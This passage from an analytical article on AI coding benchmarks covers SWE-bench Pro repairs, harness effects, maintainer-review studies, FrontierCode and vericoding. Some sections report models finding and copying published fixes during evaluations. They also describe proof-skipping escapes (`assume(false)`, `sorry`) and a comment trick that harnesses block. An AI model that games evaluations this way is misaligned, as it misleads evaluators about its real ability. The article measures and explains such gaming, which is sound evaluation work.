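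Repairing the tasks raises the highest score a model can reach. For example, when vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software, can't read the name of a Mac application, it should use the name of the application's folder. The original description told models to keep names exactly as they were, so they returned `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` and no model passed. Once the description said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that the team compared passed.

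In another task, a correct patch must update a settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading software couldn't apply the tests after a model had edited the file, so it recorded a failure. This defect caused a combined 44 failed runs for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open model. Here, repairing the software changes the result for the same patch.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected set, all but four tasks. That score isn't comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because Scale changed the descriptions and the grading and removed the tasks it could not repair. It does suggest that most of strong models' failures on the original set had causes other than poor programming. The models may still have passed some tasks by remembering the fixes, which were public before the companies trained these models.

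The corrected set can no longer rank the best models, as Claude Fable 5.1 is in second place at 99.1%, only two tasks behind the leader. Further down, the differences are large enough to be useful: GPT-6 Astra scores 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, scores 87.2%. Scale also marks 51 tasks as a hard subset, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30. The team chose these tasks because at least two of five model families had failed them, so the subset may be unfair to those families in the same way as Aider's selection of exercises.

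### Looking up the fix

*Answer lookup* means finding the published solution during the test, either in the project's stored history or on the web. The harness can prevent answer lookup but not contamination.

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI programming editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5, measured how often a model retrieved an existing fix. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an auditing agent read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort (Opus 4.8 Max). The auditor saw the task and everything the model had done, but not whether the patch had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the history stored with the project. Of the successful runs, 63% used a retrieved fix.

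Cursor then ran the models again in a closed harness, without the project's history and with no web access except to download software packages.

| Model | Open harness | Closed harness | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Opus 4.8 Max passed about 637 tasks in the open harness, roughly 400 of them (63%) with a retrieved fix. It passed only about 103 fewer in the closed harness, because it could solve most of the tasks with retrieved fixes without help. It therefore needed the published answer for about a quarter of the fixes it retrieved. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so it had needed the copied solution for about a third.

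Looking up published fixes also explains how a model can score well above 77% on the original tasks, because a published fix contains every unstated detail that the tests require. Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1%, so it failed about 94 tasks. OpenAI's agents had found about 170 tasks whose tests reject good solutions, so the model must have passed at least 76 of those.

#### How far the result generalises

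Blocking the web removes documentation as well as answers, so it could lower a model's score even if the model never looked for the fix. This effect is probably small, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the closed harness. But that small loss is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's audit, where Opus 4.6 copied from the stored history in more than 12% of its runs, and those runs made up a quarter of its passes. Opus 4.6 may have been able to solve those tasks without copying, or it may have behaved differently in Cursor's harness.

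Jain notes that models looked for fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. GPT models generally had smaller gaps than the newest Claude models, and Datacurve never saw GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 copy from the history. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. Morph lists Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 as 69.2%, which is lower than Cursor's closed result. Lookup therefore probably didn't inflate Anthropic's score nearly as much as Cursor's open result.

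Cursor's images of the test environments were also made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from theirs, according to a footnote in Jain's article. Newer images should reduce copying from stored history but not from the web, which was the source of most retrieved fixes.

Cursor has an interest in the conclusion, since Jain recommends tests built from private code and names the company's own CursorBench as an example. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and the company had no commercial reason to publish that result.

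#### A change of order

Closing the harness can rearrange a ranking as well as lower the scores. Cursor repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, which SWE-bench describes as 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages. Four of the 18 results that Jain lists show the change:

| Model and effort | Open harness | Closed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
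| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

Composer 2.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.15 points, or less than half a task, in the open harness and trails it by 3.6 points in the closed one. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap of about 5 points is needed to separate two models on 300 tasks, so neither result establishes which model is better. In the closed harness, Composer 2.5 falls from ninth place to last of the 18 models. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from fifteenth to eighth, almost entirely because other models' scores fell.

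Looking up a known fix is sensible in ordinary work, but the closed score is the better guide for problems with no published solution, such as fixing a new bug in private code or writing a proof for a new specification.

### The same models in different harnesses

AI companies usually test their models in their own agent software. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead runs every model in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. CAIS also hides the project's history and blocks GitHub. The table compares CAIS's results for two models with the companies' own figures and with Scale's leaderboard.

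| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own figures | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| Scale's leaderboard | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| CAIS's uniform harness | 50.5% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the companies' figures and by 7.2 points on Scale's leaderboard, but it trails by 6.2 points in CAIS's tests. With 731 tasks, a gap of about 3.6 points is detectable, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. An engineer who consulted only one of these sources might confidently reach the opposite conclusion from an engineer who consulted another.

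This is partly because OpenAI's models do better in OpenAI's software. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent, the score rose to 54.7%. The smallest version, GPT-5.4-nano, went from 37.4% to 52.1%. Even a uniform harness suits some models better than others. Scores from Codex are more relevant to someone who plans to use Codex, while scores from CAIS's uniform harness are more relevant to someone building an agent around a plain command line.

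Entries on Scale's leaderboard weren't all run under the same conditions either. According to its notes, only the five highest entries used the mini-swe-agent harness, and some older entries had a limit of 50 steps while the others had 250.

The original SWE-bench Pro prompt told agents not to modify the tests. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in more than 80% of their runs on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18% of their runs on SWE-bench Pro, apparently because they took the instruction to cover new tests too. Testing less may well have lowered their scores, since Dan and colleagues found that runs in which an agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This is a correlation, though, and agents may be more likely to test work that is already going well. The corrected benchmark leaves the instruction out and restores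 the test files before grading.

The harness affected scores much less on the corrected tasks. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses. Scores varied by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for variation. Token use varied more, with Kimi K3 using 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. Giving a model a proof checker also changes the harness, but none of these experiments shows which models would benefit most from that.

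### Artificial Analysis drops the benchmark

The first version of the Coding Agent Index, a ranking that averages three benchmarks, included a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched the index in May 2026 and removed the subset in June, before OpenAI published its audit, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that the subset was removed because some models had copied the solution from a project's history.

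DeepSWE replaced the SWE-bench Pro subset. As Epoch AI explains, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so agents can't find a published fix. The switch raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on the SWE-bench Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

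Removing the opportunity to copy may explain some of this, but DeepSWE differs in other ways. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, more than five times as many as SWE-bench Pro's, and its descriptions are less than half as long. Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro also helped make the case for replacing it with DeepSWE, Datacurve's own product.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In the current version, agents may use the internet, so they can read documentation as a programmer would. A rule-based scanner checks their records for signs that they looked up the project's own fix, and a language model reviews the doubtful cases. A run that used the fix scores zero. The score's reliability therefore depends on how well these checks catch copying.

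## Maintainer review: would the code be merged?

A maintainer may reject a working patch because it repeats code the project already has, changes files unrelated to the issue, or is so hard to follow that nobody wants to maintain it. Hidden tests rarely detect these problems, so a score on SWE-bench Verified or Pro doesn't show how much of a model's work a project would accept. METR had maintainers review models' patches, while FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench use software to apply criteria that experts wrote.

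### METR's blind review

METR published its study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed them. (The 31 are the ones used earlier to estimate how often the tests reject valid work.)

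METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. A maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for the decision, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the models. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader.

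The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written gold patches as a control. The projects had already merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate good code could get in this review and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model gets 34/68, or 50%. Gold patches always pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

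After this adjustment, test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than merge rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the five models had an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On those figures, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as roughly half.

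The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR's calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%. Using those values instead of 68% would give an average gap of 16 to 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers err only by rejecting good patches. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the models' adjusted scores are too high. But some maintainers may have recognised gold patches from their own projects, which would raise the 68% and lower the models' adjusted scores.

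METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of Verified, published a few weeks earlier, casts doubt on this because it found many tests that reject valid solutions. METR got similar results when it corrected for such cases, but the correction relies on the small sample of 31 patches.

### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches were rejected for the first two reasons, and these are false positives that better tests could catch. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both weak tests and poor code quality.

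The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because much of the improvement consisted of patches that now worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. Judged by test scores alone, the step to Opus 4 would have seemed much larger than the step to Sonnet 4.5.

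Overly strict reviewing doesn't explain the gap either. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met this standard, but the models' scores under it were still roughly half their test scores.

There is little evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could well be due to chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

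METR cautions that the study doesn't establish a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Another round of revision would probably fix many of the style complaints, and METR expects that better prompting could prevent a lot of them. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24 points can't simply be subtracted from a current model's score. The tasks were also small, with gold patches that changed about 17 lines on average.

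### FrontierCode: the maintainer's criteria, applied by software

Reading every patch by hand is too slow for a leaderboard that adds models every few weeks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards once and built software to apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

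Some tasks combine a series of related pull requests, and others come from informal requests. The descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. The agent also receives the project's general instructions on testing, formatting and style, as a new contributor would. The grading combines several kinds of check:

| What is checked | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests, which a language model may adapt to the patch on open-ended tasks |
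| Formatting and damage to existing code | The project's own build and checking commands |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the old code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines the patch changes, sometimes with a language model judging where the changes fall |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Running the agent's tests on the code from before the fix is a good way to catch empty tests, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the bug.

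The maintainer marks each criterion as a *blocker* or a non-blocker, and would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocker. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker, and the other three score 70%, 80% and 90%. The model's pass rate on the task is 60%, because three of the five attempts fail no blocker, but its score is the average of all five, 48%. The share of patches a maintainer would merge, as the benchmark measures it, is therefore at least as high as the FrontierCode score and usually higher.

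#### Two ways to print a warning

One task concerns a C++ program for checking data formats. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the error output, then use it for every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
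```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no ordinary test of the output could distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split each long warning between the file and the screen. The criterion is a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

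The maintainer's objection is reasonable, but in practice it would lead to a one-line review comment and a quick correction. FrontierCode gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't compile. Like METR's study, it measures how often a first draft is good enough to merge, which matters most to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

#### The first scores

At launch, Cognition reported scores on the full set of 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%.

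The sets are nested, so the scores on the easier tasks can be found by subtraction. If each model's result comes from the same effort setting throughout, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and about 55% on the middle 50, while Kimi K2.6, a much cheaper kind of model, scored about 79% and 28%. The 13.4% that Cognition emphasised covers only the hardest third of the benchmark.

### Version 2.0 and what the prompt leaves out

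Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a harder version of the benchmark. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more projects, the reference solutions change 89% more lines, and there are 43% more blockers. The tasks also include security fixes and performance improvements. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published two weeks later, reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison.

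Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks graded by tests. The agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists which features to leave out, describes how the hidden tests will compare the results, and specifies that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast. The work is very hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess the requirements.

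In formal verification, proving that a program meets a given specification is more like the NetworkX task, because the target is exact. Writing the specification from a customer's request requires noticing cases the customer forgot to mention. FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria test a similar skill, but in ordinary code without proofs.

METR's reviewers accepted 68% of human patches, which gives a baseline for what a competent contributor could expect. Cognition doesn't adjust its version 2.0 scores for such a baseline, and its standard may well be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition's reviews often found overlooked cases in the merged code, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. Some of the original pull requests might therefore fail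 the benchmark, so a model that scores 45.5% isn't necessarily less than half as good as the people who maintain these projects.

Lu and colleagues also don't report how many FrontierCode patches work correctly but fail on quality, though they cite METR's experiments as evidence that such patches are common. Without that figure, a low score could mean either that a model writes ugly code or that it gets hard tasks wrong.

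### Senior SWE-Bench: tests written after the patch

A short, informal request leaves the agent free to choose names and structure, so a correct patch may fail tests written in advance, as in SWE-bench Verified's Pylint task. SWE-bench Pro lists the names in the task description, which makes the request longer and less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the request informal, and some of its tests are written after the patch has been inspected.

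To illustrate the difference, Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and evaluating AI, compares Pro's description of its Google Books task with a chat message. The description has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 names from the code, while the message has 639 characters and mentions none. For tasks that add a feature, a *validation agent* follows experts' instructions on what behaviour to test and writes tests that fit the submitted solution. Bug-fixing tasks start from a user's report that doesn't make the cause apparent, so the agent fixing the bug has to start the program and investigate.

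The headline figure is the percentage of solutions that are "tasteful". A tasteful patch must pass both the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests, and get more than half marks on a rubric. Its "bloat" score must be below 2×, which presumably means it is less than twice as long as a reference solution. It must also score more than 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for relative taste. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 24.0%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 19.4% and GPT-5.5 at 16.0%.

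FrontierCode's tool for the same problem, mutagent, uses a language model to edit existing tests so that they fit the patch, and it can also edit the application code. In both benchmarks, a language model therefore influences what a patch has to do to pass. If that model loosens a test too much, a wrong patch gets through. Patches from two models may also face slightly different tests on the same task. A fixed test suite would prevent that, but it would reject many good answers to a loosely specified request, so some flexibility is necessary.

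### How far to trust a quality grade

Maintainers disagree about quality, and each of these benchmarks hides some of that disagreement. In METR's study, only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the results don't show how often two would have reached the same verdict. Maintainers rejected 32% of the gold patches, which suggests that they don't always agree, although standards may also have changed since the projects merged those patches. FrontierCode applies the same criteria to every model, which makes comparisons fairer, but those criteria reflect one maintainer's preferences. A different maintainer might have treated the `LOG_WARNING()` criterion as minor, which would have turned many zeros into passes.

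Lu and colleagues tested the criteria carefully. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see if it would fail. The author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out sensibly. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. Cognition says the benchmark is 81% better than SWE-bench Pro, but the launch article describes the 81% in one place as a reduction in false positives and in another as a reduction in all wrong verdicts compared with "other leading benchmarks". The article also predates Scale's repair of SWE-bench Pro, so the comparison is out of date.

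Language models that judge quality may be biased, such as towards code that resembles what they would write. METR's blind human review avoids this. The most convincing check on FrontierCode would be to give a sample of graded patches to maintainers who didn't help write the criteria and see how often they agreed with the grades. Outsiders can't run that check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to protect them from contamination.

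Cognition also has a stake in the results. It sells Devin, trains its own models and ranks them on its own benchmark, and is a customer of Anthropic, whose models have often led the table. In Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's authors, describes trusting Claude Fable 5 to run in Devin overnight. None of this shows that anyone biased the grading, and the new version of the benchmark made Cognition's own model look worse.

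### Does the order change, or only the level?

Grading for quality clearly lowers scores, but someone choosing a model has more reason to care whether it also changes which model comes first. METR's study offers the best evidence because it graded the same patches both on tests and for quality. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Despite these nearly identical scores, METR found GPT-5 "substantially weaker at code quality" than the Anthropic models, so a team that cared about readable code would have had good reason to prefer one of the Claude models.

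That doesn't prove that GPT-5 ranks lower on merge rate. With 95 tasks and merge rates around 30%, each adjusted score has a standard error of about 7 points, so by Wang's rule of thumb two models would need to be nearly 14 points apart to be ranked reliably. Maintainers also rejected code for reasons other than quality.

FrontierCode's two recent versions put eight models in a slightly different order:

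| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

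The largest change is to SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which drops from third place to sixth. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company built the model by training Kimi K3 further. Both models lost more than most on the harder tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and leads it by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the extra training carried over, and the table gives little evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version.

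The new version is more useful for telling strong models apart. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the best of the six models below it grew from 3.3 points to 14.2. The order within those six is much less certain, because the 1.1 scores come from 100 tasks, on which a gap of up to 10 points could be chance. Averaging five attempts should reduce that somewhat. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that each score comes from the effort setting at which the model scored highest, and that Cognition ran the models in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the harnesses.

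Both versions grade for quality, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Cognition's announcement of SWE-2 includes results from two benchmarks that rely on tests, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 55.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 27.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 20.3% |
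| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% | 37.7% | 7.6% |

The choice of tasks can change how models rank even when the grading criteria stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 is second on Terminal-Bench 4 and sixth on DeepSWE, though both are graded by tests. SWE-2 beats it by 5.6 points on one of these benchmarks and trails it by 28.5 on the other. Fable's second place on FrontierCode, which grades code quality, is therefore not necessarily a reward for better code.

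Claude Opus 4.8's results are similarly mixed. It beat GPT-5.5 on Senior SWE-Bench and on FrontierCode's hardest tasks (13.4% to 6.3%), but GPT-5.5 scored higher on the Coding Agent Index after DeepSWE was added. That fits METR's finding about GPT-5. But Opus 4.8 also led GPT-5.5 in the companies' own figures for SWE-bench Pro, which has no quality criteria. METR's comparison is the only one here that changed the grading while keeping the same tasks and patches, and its sample is too small to rank the models by merge rate.

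## Writing code with proofs: the vericoding benchmark

FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench judge code quality as well as behaviour, but they still rely partly on tests. In *vericoding*, a proof checker replaces the tests. The model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and published the largest set of such tasks, in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

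This work requires skills that ordinary programming doesn't. The programmer has to write down facts about a loop that a human reader would take for granted, and find theorems that the proof can use. The programmer may have to restructure working code before anyone can prove it correct. When the checker rejects a proof, the programmer has to work out what the proof is missing, which may not be clear from the error message.

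### Finding the largest number in an array

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method finds the largest element of an array:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
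    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which the caller must guarantee. The method needs it because an empty array has no largest element. The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which the method guarantees when it finishes: no element is larger than `m`, and `m` is in the array. Without the requirement that `m` is in the array, a program could return the largest element plus one and still meet the specification. In a vericoding task, the model gets the specification and writes everything between the outer braces.

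The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here `k` is the number of elements examined so far. The invariants state that `k` stays within bounds, that none of the first `k` elements is larger than `m`, and that `m` is one of them. Dafny has to prove three things:

1. The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point `k` is 1 and `m` is `a[0]`, so `m` is the largest of the one element examined.
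2. Each pass preserves them. If they hold for `k` elements, the `if` line makes them hold for `k + 1`.
3. When the loop ends, they imply the postconditions. The loop ends when `k` is no longer less than the array's length, and the invariants prevent `k` from exceeding the length, so the two are equal. The first `k` elements are then the whole array.

Suppose the programmer leaves out the middle invariant. The program still gives the right answer for every array, but Dafny rejects it. Dafny reasons only from the invariants and the exit condition, because the loop could repeat any number of times and Dafny doesn't run it. For the array [3, 9], the remaining invariants allow the loop to end with `k` = 2 and `m` = 3, because 3 is in the array. The postcondition is false in that state, so Dafny can't prove it, even though the real program never reaches that state.

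Dafny then reports that it could not prove the postcondition. The programmer has to decide whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or an invariant is missing. Tan (2026) points out in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a verifier's feedback doesn't always reveal which missing step made a proof fail.

The missing invariant is easy to guess in this case, because it is the postcondition with `k` in place of the array's length. The same trick works for Tan's example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, where the invariant is that the sum so far equals i(i + 1)/2. Invariants for many textbook algorithms are much harder to find. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 such algorithms, gives the example of red-black trees, a data structure that rebalances itself as a program adds items. Proving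 that one rotation keeps the items in order is fairly easy, but proving that a full insertion is correct is hard because the proof has to show that the entire tree stays balanced.

### Automatic solvers and explicit proofs

Dafny translates its checks into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove them automatically. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Lean leaves more of the proof to the programmer, who usually writes it as a series of *tactics*, commands that each simplify or prove part of the remaining goal. Lean's small core program, the kernel, then checks the proof.

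Zhao and colleagues print the same search program in all three languages. It searches a sorted list for the first value at least as large as a target, and the proof must show that every value after it is also at least as large as the target.

In Dafny, the program states this fact in one line, and the solver proves it. The Verus version needs a short proof block that also converts Rust's fixed-size integers to the unlimited integers of the specification. In Lean, the loop becomes a function that calls itself. One of its arguments is a proof that all earlier values are below the target, which is the loop invariant in another form. For the later values, the programmer writes out a proof that, because the list is sorted, each is at least as large as the one found, which is at least as large as the target. The last step uses the library theorem `Int.le_trans`, which the programmer has to know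 or look up.

Models make different mistakes in each language. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash corrected most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax and type errors through all 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent theorems or failed to apply real ones.

AlgoVeri gives equivalent specifications in all three languages, so its scores are the fairest comparison of the languages' difficulty. A solution counts in the table only if the verifier accepted it and a language model judged that it implemented the requested algorithm.

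| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (15 repair rounds) | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (8 repair rounds) | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny was clearly the easiest language for both models. Lean was not always the hardest, since GPT-5.3 Codex solved as many tasks in Lean as in Verus, nine in each.

Dafny's automated solver can run forever or give up on a true statement. A Dafny proof is also only as trustworthy as the solver, which is a large program, and researchers have found bugs in such solvers. Lean's kernel is far smaller, so an engineer who needs the strongest assurance may have good reason to use Lean even though models perform worse with it.

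### Building 12,504 tasks

Bursuc and colleagues took some tasks from earlier verification benchmarks, including VerifiedCogen (Verus) and Verina (Lean), deleting the existing code and proofs and keeping the specifications. They took others from programming benchmarks such as HumanEval and APPS, a large collection of Python problems, and from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. These had only English descriptions, so language models wrote many of the formal specifications. The team also wrote a new set, BigNum, about arithmetic on very large numbers, which is common in cryptography.

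Language models then translated specifications from one language to another, using the verifier's error messages to correct their translations. Of the 12,504 specifications, 6,174 are new or newly translated.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications released | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 | 12,504 |
| Usable after quality checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 | 10,868 |
| Tasks in the main results | 2,161 | 2,166 | 2,361 | 6,688 |

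Most of the drop in Lean's last row comes from FVAPPS, a set of 4,006 tasks. The team reported this set separately because the tasks' specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

In each task, the model receives a file with a specification and gaps for the code and proof. The harness inserts the model's answers and runs the verifier. If the verifier rejects the file, the model gets the error message and its failed code, and tries again. It has five attempts in all, or ten on BigNum, and can't search a library of theorems. Most tasks have solutions of under 100 lines.

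### Blocking trivial answers

Every verifier provides ways to skip a proof. A Dafny or Verus programmer can write `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. A Lean programmer can write `sorry` in place of a proof. These are useful in unfinished work, but a model could use them to cheat, so the harness rejects any answer that contains them. It also prevents the model from changing the specification. The team worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would turn the specification between them into a comment, but no model did this.

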